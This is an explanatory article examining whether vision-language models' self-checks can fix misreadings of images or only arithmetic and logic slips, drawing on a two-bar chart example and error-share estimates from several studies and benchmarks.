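# Whether self-correction in vision-language models fixes perceptual errors or only logical ones

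## How a vision-language model reasons, and what correcting a misreading requires

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to read charts, photographs, forms and geometry diagrams. For example, someone might upload a bar chart and ask what the bars add up to. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often check their work as they go. They may redo a sum or write that they are looking at the picture again. Whether such a check ever fixes a misread bar, or only the arithmetic based on it, depends a good deal on what information the model can use while it writes.

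### From pixels to tokens

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each converted into a list of numbers (a vector). An image must also be converted into vectors before a language model can use it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, describes the usual design. A vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of vectors, a connector makes those vectors usable by the language model, and the language model processes and generates text. The encoder commonly cuts the image into small square patches, makes a vector for each, and passes the vectors through layers that combine information from different patches. The vectors that reach the language model are called image tokens.

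According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers, Claude's image patches measure 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture 1,000 pixels square becomes a grid of 36 by 36, or 1,296 image tokens. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 patches. Some designs compress further, such as Qwen3-VL, which uses a small network to merge every two-by-two block of encoder outputs into a single token (Qwen, 2025). Large pictures may also be shrunk before they are divided into patches. On Anthropic's standard tier, an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is reduced to 1,456 by 819, and the company warns that resizing can make text less legible.

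The model receives an image as hundreds or thousands of vectors, so it has to infer the height of a bar in a chart from them rather than read it as a number. If the encoder loses a detail, that detail stays missing each time the model rechecks its answer, unless a tool crops or enlarges the image and encodes it again.

The language model then writes one token at a time. Each token comes from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it, written p(tᵢ | v, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), where v stands for the image tokens and t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ for the text so far, including the question. The model uses this earlier material through attention. At each step, it gives every earlier position a weight, with the weights summing to one, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. *A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) explains that Qwen2.5-VL puts image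 tokens into the same sequence as the text and treats them like any other token.

The image tokens stay available while the model writes, but the model may give them little weight at any particular step. A model without image tools can "look again" only by attending again to the image tokens it had from the start.

### The model's own text as a second source

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Developers often release a model in two versions, a thinking model trained to reason at length before answering and an instruct model that follows instructions directly. In both versions, each sentence the model writes joins the sequence, so the model can attend to it just as it attends to the image tokens. Once the model has written "the right-hand bar is 51", it can get the bar's height either by interpreting a spread of image vectors or by reading that sentence,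 which states the value outright.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, measured how much a model's written text can replace the image. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B drawings of six or seven coloured objects and asked how many had a given colour. At a chosen point in the answer, they blocked all further attention to the image tokens but kept everything the model had already computed. The resulting drop in accuracy shows how much the model still needed the image. When the model reasoned step by step, blocking attention after 32 tokens lowered accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking it after the first token, and blocking it after 64 tokens lowered accuracy only a little.

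Length alone does not explain this. When the researchers supplied a written list of every object's attributes, cutting off the image did no harm to overall accuracy. The same list with the colours left out gave no such protection. In a related counting task they timed the cut by what the model itself had written, and the loss was large before the model had stated the colours it needed and smaller afterwards. (The visible words are not quite the whole story. Two runs with identical opening text could still differ in how much they needed the image, depending on whether the model had access to it while processing the question. Earlier positions presumably carry along some visual information of their own.)

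Relying on a value the model has already written saves work and does no harm if the value is right. But the model can reuse a wrong value just as easily. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) frames a re-check as a competition between rebuilding the evidence from the current image and retracing the reasoning already in the model's text.

### A chart with two bars

Suppose a chart has two bars, of heights 42 and 57, and the question asks for their total. The right answer is 99.

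In case A, the model reads the second bar as 51. It adds 42 and 51 correctly and answers 93.

In case B, the model reads both bars correctly, then slips in the addition and answers 89.

Case A contains a perceptual error, a false statement about what the image shows. The error here is in a value, but it could also be in a count, shape or position. Case B contains a logical error, a faulty inference or calculation from content the model read correctly. (Some researchers classify calculation errors separately.) The distinction applies to statements rather than whole tasks, since a model can fail a geometry problem by misreading an angle, or fail a counting problem by miscounting objects it identified correctly. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies whole tasks, with object counting as perception and mathematics as reasoning, which is sensible for comparing benchmarks.

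In case B, the model can correct its error by adding the numbers again. The text already contains 42 and 57, which add up to 99, not the 89 written there. The model doesn't need the image to make this correction.

In case A, adding again gives 93, and subtracting 51 from 93 gives 42, as it should. However many times the model rechecks its working, every step will hold, because each follows from the one before. The error is in a premise, and nothing distinguishes that premise from any other number.

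More careful arithmetic would not help. If a different chart had bars that really were 42 and 51, a model that read it correctly could write exactly the same text as in case A, and its answer of 93 would be right. A check based only on the written text therefore cannot distinguish the two situations. Approving the text leaves the misreading in place, while rejecting it also throws out the correct answer on the other chart. Only the height of the bar differs, so without a new reading of the bar, the model could get from 51 to 57 only by luck.

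Real charts and their questions sometimes contain redundant information that can expose an error from the text alone. For example, the slices of a pie chart should sum to 100 percent, and a multiple-choice question may not offer 93 among its options. If the question mentioned a total of 99, the model could even infer the missing 57 by subtraction. The two-bar chart is a clean test because it has no such redundancy.

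### Reflection, correction and looking again

Reflection is text in which a model questions or re-checks its earlier reasoning, whether or not anything changes. Models learn many of the stock phrases for this from training on long worked solutions. Jin and colleagues distinguish visual reflection, with phrases like "Let me double-check the image", from verbal reflection, with phrases like "Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong". Both labels describe what the model writes, which doesn't establish what it computed.

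*Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes self-correction as identifying and rectifying mistakes in one's own output. Identifying a mistake has two parts, detecting that something is wrong and locating the faulty step, which the model must then repair. In case A, the model has to notice that 93 is wrong, trace the error to the second bar rather than the first bar or the addition, and replace 51 with 57. A model could detect the error but fail to locate it. For example, it might suspect the total, add the same two numbers again, and conclude that 93 is correct.

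*Sherlock* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes step-wise correction, in which the model corrects an earlier step while still reasoning, from response-wise correction, in which a further instruction asks it to revise a finished answer. To test step-wise correction, Ding and Zhang had another model corrupt one influential step in the first half of a chain of thought, then let the original model continue from there. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "however" or "check", appeared after the corrupted step in only 10.4 percent of responses from LLaVA-CoT and 9.4 percent from VL-Rethinker, both reasoning models. Within those responses, the final answer was right 27.9 percent of the time for LLaVA-CoT and 63.8 percent for VL-Rethinker.

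The most important term for perceptual errors is visual re-examination, a re-check in which the new reading depends on the image and not only on the text already written. This means that if the bar had been a different height, the new reading would have been different too. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests this by changing the image partway through. A model reasons about one image, the researchers swap in another and recompute its image tokens from scratch, and the model continues from a sentence announcing a second look. If the model really re-examines the image, it should detect that its earlier reasoning no longer fits.

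An ordinary transcript offers weaker evidence, as two examples from He and colleagues show. They asked a small model, InternLM-XComposer-2-7B, how many chairs were in a picture, and it answered two, both blue. When asked to consider whether it had missed any details, it correctly answered three and mentioned a white chair. The model seems to have corrected a perceptual error. The prompt hinted that something was missing, and three was one of only four options, but a model that was guessing would have been unlikely to mention the white chair. On another picture, the same prompt led the model to change a correct answer, "cylinder", to a wrong one, "sphere". Both times, the model wrote that it had reviewed the image.

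### What re-checking achieves in text alone

Text-only models already had trouble with self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied intrinsic self-correction, where a model revises its answer without outside feedback. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again. On a sample of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. When the researchers used the true answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. GPT-4 could fix some of its mistakes, but it could not reliably tell which answers needed fixing.

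Part of this is plain bookkeeping. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, defines the recovery rate as the share of wrong answers that revision puts right, and the harm rate as the share of right answers that it spoils. The net change in accuracy is then

(1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate.

A model that starts at 95.5 percent accuracy has little to gain from self-correction. Even if it fixes half of its errors, changing about 2.4 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones would cancel the gain.

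Later work is more encouraging. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that five newer models gained most consistently on satisfiability problems, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Revision corrected about 66 percent of the initial errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1 percent of cases. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check by putting the values into the formula and seeing whether it holds. Case B is similar because everything needed for the check is in writing.

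In case A, the model has to check its reasoning against a bar in a picture, which lies outside the text under review. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, have evidence that models find it harder to check against an image than against a written source. They gave ten reasoning models questions that each model could answer unaided, and planted one false statement about the image at the start of the model's reasoning. With photographs, the models overcame the false statement and answered correctly 50 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent when a written passage containing the same fact replaced the photograph. The evidence was outside the model's reasoning in both versions, so the need to consult a source cannot by itself explain the gap. For charts, the figures were 69 percent with the picture and 79 percent with the underlying data table, a much smaller difference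 that was statistically significant for only half of the models.

These trials were also easier than case A in one respect. The models had shown that they could read the relevant fact, so a second look, if they took one, was likely to succeed. A model that has already misread 57 as 51 may make the same mistake when it looks again.

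## Three views of what self-correction repairs

Researchers disagree about what happens when a model misreads a bar of height 57 as 51 and then checks its work. The textual view is that the model checks only its text, so the 51 remains. The control view is that the model could reread the bar but seldom does so unless pushed to. The persistence view is that some misreadings recur however often the model rereads the image, because the image tokens lack a detail or because the model is biased toward a different reading. These names are ours, and some researchers hold parts of more than one view.

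### The textual view

The case for this view has four premises.

1. It is easier for a model to reuse a value it has written than to read the image again.
2. As the chain of thought grows, the model draws more on its text and less on the image.
3. Training that rewards right answers does not require a new reading of the image to follow a phrase like "let me check the image".
4. Checking the text alone can expose a logical error, but not a misreading that fits the rest of the text.

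If these premises are right, re-checking repairs logic and arithmetic but carries misreadings of the image forward. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* attributes the problem to "textual reasoning inertia", a tendency to continue the line of reasoning in the earlier text. Jin and colleagues support the second premise. In the chains of thought they examined, remarks questioning the reasoning became more common until about the middle of the chain, while remarks questioning the reading of the image declined steadily. They also suspect that developers have trained open reasoning models too heavily on mathematics problems with checkable answers, at the expense of other abilities.

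*MIRL* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, gives the argument a mathematical form. It divides a response into an early description of the image, the reasoning that follows, and the answer, and proposes that

I(answer; image | question) ≤ I(description; image | question).

Each side is a mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. The inequality means the answer can carry no more information about the image than the description does. This is why reasoning from "42 and 51" cannot recover the 57 in the two-bar example.

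However, the inequality applies only if the image affects the answer solely through the description. A vision-language model could instead return to the image tokens and pick up what the description missed. *MIRL* offers the inequality as an analogy and concludes only that recovery is unlikely. Experiments are needed to determine whether models work from their descriptions alone. The textual view is therefore easier to defend as a claim about what models usually do than about what they can do.

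### The control view

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* also supplies much of the case for the control view. In its image-swap test, models often missed the swap when it happened mid-reasoning, even though they could mostly read the new images when shown them alone. The paper calls this "a failure of control, not capability". On this view, the model can read such images and still has the image tokens, but lacks something to make it use them. If a user's instruction or extra attention to the image restores the reading, the failure is a habit that developers could change.

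A model also has to know what to check. *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) separates critique, judging which steps of a written solution are wrong and why, from correction. In its tests, the best models could correct most wrong answers when people wrote the critiques, but did much worse with their own. On this account, critique is the weaker step. The paper's remedy, LookBack, turns the claims in a solution into questions about the image. In the example of the misread bar, a model asked "Is this solution correct?" could approve the solution after checking only the sum. With LookBack, it would have to answer "Is the right-hand bar 51?"

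Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification*, argue that models often fail to check their doubts against the relevant part of the image. Most models, they argue, revise their answers in text without consulting the image. Many models with image tools do inspect parts of the picture, but they choose those parts according to the user's question, so they may never inspect the place where their reasoning went wrong. The MIRROR method trains a model to state a doubt about its answer, have a tool mark the relevant region, and answer again from the marked image.

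Another argument is that checking a reading can be easier than producing one. In *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification*, An, Kim and Yoon (2026) improved recognition by having models answer "Does the picture have a…?" about labels that a separate vision model had proposed. They think the image tokens carry rough, word-like concepts, too coarse for picking the right label out of a thousand but good enough for judging whether a proposed label suits the scene. This supports the control view less than it may appear to, because the models were checking another system's labels, not their own readings. Common sense can also flag an unlikely label, such as a swimming cap at a political rally, but it is little help in deciding whether a bar's height is 51 or 57.

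### The persistence view

All of these remedies assume that a second look would give a better reading. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that for many visual tasks it would not. Current models encode the image before they start to reason, and so before the reasoning has shown which details matter. Details can go missing between the picture and the encoder's vectors (the encoding gap) or between those vectors and the form the language model receives (the projection gap). Gao and colleagues bound the resulting error:

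error in the answer ≤ L × (encoding gap + projection gap),

where L is a constant that reflects how sharply the right answer changes with the visual details.

This is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that a model with large gaps must make mistakes. Their stronger argument is that if two pictures need different answers but end up with the same representation, the model cannot answer both correctly. A model that received identical tokens for a bar of 51 and a bar of 57 would gain nothing from looking again or reasoning for longer. Gao and colleagues expect the representation to lose mostly details that are hard to put into words, such as exact distances and whether two lines cross, and to keep the identity of objects. The height of an unlabelled bar seems to be the same kind of detail as an exact distance.

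Other researchers have tried to find where such details disappear. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) links failures on questions about fine detail to losses in the connector between the encoder and the language model. For charts, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) used linear probes, simple models that predict one property from a network's internal vectors. The probes recovered the positions of plotted points reliably from the vision encoders of three models, but less reliably from the language models' layers. In those charts, at least, the encoder had kept the positions and the difficulty arose after it. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that a language model could largely make up for visual features that the researchers had deliberately weakened. A detail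 that seems lost may therefore only be hard to extract, in which case another attempt could succeed.

Accurate image tokens don't help if the model's expectations override them. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on altered images of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs, and the models tended to give the usual count. In one model they probed, the encoder's output distinguished four legs from five, so the error arose later, where knowledge about dogs could outweigh the visual evidence. Asking the models to double-check helped only slightly. Expectations can also come from the image itself. When one cell in a grid broke the pattern, the models often gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested.

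A plain chart with two bars gives a model little reason to expect particular values. But if the second bar were labeled "US states" and had a height of 57, a model might well read it as 50, and do so again on a second look.

### How the views fit together

To repair a misreading by looking again, a model has to take a new reading from the image, get it right this time, and then use the new value in place of the old one. The probability of a repair of this kind is the product

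P(look) × P(right | look) × P(keep | look and right).

On the textual view, P(look) is low when a model checks itself in the ordinary way. On the control view, the right prompt, training or tool would raise it. On the persistence view, P(right | look) may be close to zero for some errors, however high P(look) is. These views are compatible. There has been much less debate about P(keep | look and right), though *Recompute or Reuse?* found that a model's old reasoning could still affect its later answers after it had corrected itself.

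Whether a second look corrects a misreading depends largely on the kind of misreading. An occasional misreading appears in only some readings of an image, so a new look has a fair chance of correcting it. A persistent misreading comes back each time the model reads the same image. One response might contain both. For example, a model describing a poster might misread a large bar that it usually gets right, misread a footnote that became illegible when the software shrank the picture, and count three stripes on a familiar logo that has four. Making the model look again could correct its reading of the bar, but probably not of the footnote or the logo.

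The textual and control views conflict if the textual view holds that a model cannot reread an image properly while its old reasoning is still in its context. Few supporters of the textual view seem to claim this. Jin and colleagues, for instance, recommend zooming in and using external tools, which makes sense only if models can use the new evidence.

### The misread bar under three tests

The views can be compared using the chart in which the model misread the second bar as 51. In a self-prompted re-check, the model writes that it will look at the chart again, then continues with the same image tokens and all its earlier text. In a fresh reading, the model gets the same image without its earlier text. With a zoomed crop, a tool cuts out the second bar and the axis, enlarges them and encodes the result as new image tokens, keeping the earlier text. The last row of the table assumes that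 the model expected to see 51.

| View | Self-prompted re-check | Fresh reading without the old text | Zoomed crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | 51 | 57, if the misreading was occasional | 51, unless the model uses the crop over its old text |
| Control | Usually 51; 57 if training has taught the model to look | 57 | 57, if the model reads the crop |
| Persistence, from lost detail | 51 or another wrong value | 51 or another wrong value | 57, if enlargement restores the detail |
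| Persistence, from expectation | 51 | 51 | 51, unless the crop removes what prompted the expectation |

Nearly everyone expects the model to answer 51 on the self-prompted re-check, so its failure to correct itself there does little to separate the views about the cause. The fresh reading is more informative. If the model now usually answers 57, its old text was probably the obstacle. If it keeps answering 51, the problem lies in the image tokens or in how the model interprets them. *Recompute or Reuse?* comes close to this test by stopping a model's new answer from attending to its old reasoning.

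If the fresh reading fails and the crop succeeds, the original tokens probably lacked the detail or made it too hard to extract. The crop might also work by removing misleading context. Vo and colleagues found that models counted better without the background. Gao and colleagues are less hopeful about tools, because the model still reasons in text after the tool has run.

Distinguishing the textual view from the control view requires another comparison that keeps the old text and changes only the prompt or the training. The evidence here conflicts: *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* found that a separate user instruction restored much of the lost accuracy, but *Recompute or Reuse?* found no reliable gain from a prompt alone.

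A single run of any of these tests shows little, because an occasional misreading can disappear by chance. The specific wrong answer also matters. *Chartographer* (2026), a study that alters charts after a model has answered correctly, separates repeats of the old answer from new wrong answers. A model might repeat its answer because it was insensitive to the change or because it had memorized the chart or question during training. A new wrong answer might come from a failed attempt to reread the chart or from faulty reasoning. So a model that changes its answer from 51 to 54 hasn't copied its old value, but it may still not have reread the bar.

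### The questions that divide the views

1. How many errors are perceptual? If most are logical, checking the text could repair most mistakes, even if the textual view is right.
2. When a model writes that it is looking again, does the new reading depend on the image? The control view needs cases in which a suitable trigger makes it do so.
3. What does the model rely on when it does not look? Removing the old text should help if the model is copying from it, but not if the model is answering from general expectations.
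4. Can a model find a perceptual error in a written solution? Without that ability, it would not know which part of the image to re-examine.
5. Which misreadings survive a fresh look? The more there are, the less a model gains from simply looking more often.
6. Can training and tools make a re-check use the image, and are the new readings then correct? A model could learn to look more often and still read the bar as 51.

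## How much of the error is perceptual

The more wrong answers contain a misreading of the image, the fewer a check of the text alone can repair. Researchers usually estimate the share with misreadings by sorting wrong answers by cause. Their estimates range from a little under half to three quarters, though they used different models, questions and ways of sorting.

### Counts on mathematics and logic questions

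In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 wrong answers by hand and classed 67.0 percent as perceptual errors, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure. The algebra or logic that followed a misreading was often sound. The remaining errors were in reasoning (applying the wrong theorem, for example), calculation, or consistency between the working and the final answer. The answers came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that the team had trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The questions came from Geometry3K, MMK12, LogicVista and MathVerse.

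*Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower share. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 308 of 1,000 MathVista questions wrong, and GPT-5, acting as judge, classified 51.3 percent of those errors as perceptual. Qwen had misjudged curves, misidentified geometric figures and misread stem-and-leaf plots.

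GRPO training cut total errors to 299 but left the perceptual share almost unchanged. Tu and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to answer from an image much as it would from a detailed written description of it, cut the total to 264 and the perceptual share to 45.8 percent. With this method, perceptual errors fell from about 158 before training to 121, while all other errors fell from 150 to 143. If GPT-5's labels are right, most of the improvement came from reading images more accurately.

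*ThinkWise* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in the types of error. Its training method encourages longer reasoning only when the model is already giving the image enough attention. The researchers labelled 200 wrong answers per model, drawn from a counting benchmark and from MMK12, MMMU-Pro and We-Math. With this training, the share of perceptual errors was 8.4 percentage points lower than without it. The share of what they call ineffective deep reasoning, in which the chain of thought drifts away from the visual evidence, was 6.1 points lower. The share of reasoning errors was 5.9 points higher, and that of calculation errors was 8.5 points higher.

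Because each sample contained 200 errors, we can't tell from these figures whether the trained model made more calculation errors per hundred questions. Zhou and colleagues think it did not, and that the same kinds of error make up a larger share of a smaller total. But correcting a misreading can also expose a later mistake, so the model may still get the question wrong. Wang and colleagues looked at 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the image. After they retrained the model to depend more on the image, it answered 41 percent correctly, still misread the image on 24 percent, and failed in some other way on 25 percent. (The published shares add up to 90 percent.)

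### Humanity's First Exam

The largest count covers 18 recent models and comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Of these, 316 include an image. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. People working with only pen and paper answered 90.8 percent of the originals correctly, usually in about a minute.

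Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The main score measures how reliably a model gets a whole family right. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The family's score is the product of this figure over its four questions. The score is severe. One wrong answer in six cuts a question's figure from 1 to 1/3, and two cut it to 1/15. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8 percent of single answers right but scored 92.4 percent on families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 68.7 percent of single answers right and scored 18.6 percent on families.

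The models gave 5,552 wrong answers. For each model and question with at least one wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2 read one of them alongside the question, the image and the correct answer, and named a primary cause. Weighting each cause by the number of wrong answers that model gave to that question, 73 percent of the errors were perceptual. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31 percent of all errors, and miscounting objects for 23 percent. Another 8 percent came from answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been changed.

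The 73 percent is a share of all wrong answers, including those to the 228 questions with no image to misread. The perceptual share must be higher among questions with images.

In 40 percent of the labelled cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. The same was true of 173 of the 303 counting errors. Errors this small leave very little evidence in the text for a check to find. In 16 percent of the labelled cases, the error involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped by another, such as keys bunched on a ring.

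On the candidate questions, models did best on mathematical tasks and worst on vision, while people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks.

On average, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes, where asking again might have helped. This split only loosely matches the one between persistent and occasional misreadings, because it also covers text questions. Six failures in a row also don't prove that an error is permanent, since a model that misreads an image 80 percent of the time will misread it six times in a row in about 26 percent of cases.

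The failures seem tied to particular questions more than to whole skills. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had it on just one of the four questions, and different models tended to fail the same one. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Those models can evidently do the task in general, and something specific to that question makes them fail.

### What extra reasoning repairs

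Kelly and colleagues ran the models at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. When they cut Gemini 4 Carbon from high effort to low, its family score on mathematical and algorithmic tasks fell by 42.4 points, from 97.5 percent to 55.1. On vision tasks it fell by 3.1 points, from 69.9 to 66.8.

The averages over all 18 models follow the same pattern. High effort added 29.7 points on logical deduction and 28.5 on questions with strict constraints on the answer. It added 5.0 points on charts and 1.9 on counting objects.

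Individual models vary a good deal around these averages. With extra effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19.8 points on vision, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14.2 despite writing more than twenty times as many reasoning tokens. Chance may explain part of such swings, since there were only 51 vision families. The researchers could also turn reasoning off in Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its vision score rose from 14.9 percent with no reasoning to 30.5 at low effort, but did not improve further at high effort, where it was 29.2. Its score on mathematical tasks kept rising, from 2.2 percent to 56.5 and then 69.6.

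A longer chain of thought gives a model room to re-check its work, but the model may also use that room to plan, list objects one by one or write down intermediate results. If models often looked again and corrected what they had misread, the vision scores should have risen more than they did. The flat scores fit both the textual view, that the models weren't really looking, and the persistence view, that they looked and saw the same thing.

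### Sorting errors by test instead of by label

All of these counts depend on a person or a model reading a wrong answer and deciding what caused it. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) object that such analyses use different categories from one benchmark to the next, vary with the annotator and usually cover only one model. Their benchmark, MATHLENS, instead classifies errors by giving the model further tests.

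Each of its 926 geometry problems starts as a list of facts in symbolic form, for example that angle ABC measures 50 degrees. From this list, the researchers produce a diagram, a complete description in words, and about seven short questions called probes. Each probe asks about one fact and offers two choices, such as ABC or ABD for "Which angle has measure of 50?" The main question leaves out whatever the diagram shows, so the model can't solve the problem from the wording alone.

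The model attempts the problem from the diagram, then from the description, and also answers the probes. When it gets the diagram version wrong, the other two results determine the type of error:

| | Solves the problem from the description | Fails from the description |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the probes** | Multimodal-specific | Reasoning |
| **Fails the probes** | Perception | Perception and reasoning |

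Multimodal-specific errors appear only when the model has to combine perception and reasoning. With the chart whose bars are 42 and 57, a model makes this kind of error if it picks 57 when asked whether the second bar is 51 or 57, and adds 42 and 57 correctly when given them in words, but answers 93 from the chart. In the models that Chung and colleagues studied, reinforcement learning mostly reduced the errors that involved both perception and reasoning. Many of those problems were still answered wrongly, but now fell into the multimodal-specific class, which shrank least.

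It is hard to say what goes wrong in such cases. The model might read the bar correctly and then lose track of the value, or it might misread the bar when no probe points to it, which anyone reading its chain of thought would call a perceptual error. A probe shows the model where to look and includes the right answer as one of two options, so passing it is easier than finding the fact unaided. A model that can't read one of the seven facts also has an even chance of guessing that probe correctly. The researchers tried four options and found that weaker models then became more biased towards particular positions and wrong answers. They also accept that the multimodal-specific errors may include low-level visual difficulties, such as locating the right part of the diagram. Some of these errors are therefore probably misreadings.

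The benchmark's accuracy figures allow another estimate, because the diagram and the description contain the same facts. OpenAI's o3 got 38.6 percent of the problems wrong when working from newly drawn diagrams and 25.5 percent wrong when working from descriptions, so it made about a third fewer errors when it had the facts in words. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking made 55 percent fewer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made only 9 percent fewer, because it got 61.1 percent of the problems wrong even with every fact in writing.

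This is far below the 51.3 percent that Tu and colleagues found for the same model on MathVista. The two figures come from different questions and measure different things. A label records whether a wrong answer contains a misreading, while the comparison with text shows whether the model would have answered correctly given the correct facts. A model that reasons poorly can misread the diagram in half of its wrong answers and still get most of those problems wrong after reading the diagram correctly.

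Chung and colleagues also report that two models got better at the probes after further training on text alone, which the textual view would not predict. The models' responses included "Wait" and "But wait" more often on probes they got right only after the training than on probes they had answered correctly all along. The researchers conclude that reflection partly explains the improvement, and they show examples in which a model starts with a misreading and then corrects it. The count is weaker evidence than the examples, because the probes that the original model failed are likely to be harder, and a model may write these words more often on hard questions whether or not doing so helps. Still, the examples are a reason not to assume that reflection never repairs a misreading.

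### How far to trust the labels

| Source | Model | Questions | Errors labelled | Who labelled them | Perceptual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B after GRPO | Geometry3K, MMK12, LogicVista, MathVerse | 200 | The researchers | 67.0% |
| Tu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista | 308 | GPT-5 | 51.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ThinkWise and a comparison model | Counting, MMK12, MMMU-Pro, We-Math | 200 per model | The researchers | 8.4 points lower with ThinkWise |
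| Kelly and colleagues | 18 models | Humanity's First Exam | 1,492, standing for 5,552 | Claude Fable 5.2; Gemini 4 Carbon as a cross-check | 73% |

These schemes give each wrong answer a single main label, and a misreading tends to take priority because it comes first. Zhou and colleagues explicitly count an error as a reasoning error only if the model perceived the image correctly, and as a calculation error only if the reasoning was also correct. They would therefore count an answer with both a misread bar and a bad sum as a perceptual error. This overstates how many answers a correct reading would fix. But it is the right way to count when evaluating a check limited to the text, because the answer would still be wrong if the check fixed the sum but not the misread bar.

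The share of errors counted as perceptual also depends on how the categories are defined. Tu and colleagues told GPT-5 to count misread answer options and failures to extract information as perceptual, but some of those errors may not involve the image. The "ineffective deep reasoning" category in *ThinkWise* covers reasoning from incorrect premises, so it could include misreadings.

When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated Claude Fable 5.2's labelling of the exam errors, the two models chose the same cause in 84 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81. The models attributed 72 and 73 percent of the errors to perception. This strong agreement shows that the labels are repeatable, but they could still be wrong. Both judges are among the models under test and make perceptual errors themselves, and the researchers checked only a sample of the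 labels by hand.

The design of the questions also makes errors easier for the judges to classify. Each question tests one ability, so a wrong answer to "how many mugs" almost has to be a miscount. But a model could list every mug correctly and then add up the list wrongly, and a judge might not notice that the error was in the calculation.

The biggest reservation about the 73 percent figure is how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They started from model mistakes that people had shared on social media, and kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. If models rarely fail at arithmetic, few arithmetic questions will pass these filters. The researchers also dropped questions that too many people got wrong, which probably favoured vision questions too, because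 people did best on those. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the data collection, so the questions were not chosen to defeat them. But the 73 percent describes errors on questions chosen to expose blind spots, and the share in everyday use could be quite different.

MathVista and the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used did not go through this filter, so 51 and 67 percent are better guides to ordinary mathematics with pictures. However, both figures come from small models released in 2025. Misreadings may make up a larger or smaller share of stronger models' errors, depending on whether reasoning or perception has improved more.

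### The ceiling on a logic-only re-check

Let s be the perceptual share of wrong answers, q the fraction of perceptual errors that a re-check repairs, and r the fraction of the others that it repairs. The share of all wrong answers repaired is then

s × q + (1 − s) × r.

If 67 of 100 wrong answers are perceptual, a re-check that repairs half of the other 33 and none of the 67 repairs about 16 in total. Even a perfect check of logic and arithmetic could repair no more than 33. With 73 perceptual errors, the re-check repairs 13 or 14 and the perfect check at most 27. With the 51.3 percent from MathVista, the re-check repairs about 24 and the perfect check at most 49.

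Half is a generous rate for many kinds of question, although the models that Stav and colleagues tested did better on satisfiability problems. Checking can't repair some of the non-perceptual errors. Tu and colleagues' categories include gaps in factual knowledge, which a model can't fill by rereading its working, and ambiguous questions or suspect answer keys.

Setting q to zero is a little too pessimistic, though. The text alone sometimes contains enough redundant information to expose a misreading, and Chung and colleagues' examples suggest that models occasionally recover from one. Small changes in q matter a great deal because s is large. If the re-check also repaired a quarter of the 67 misreadings, it would repair about 33 answers instead of 16.

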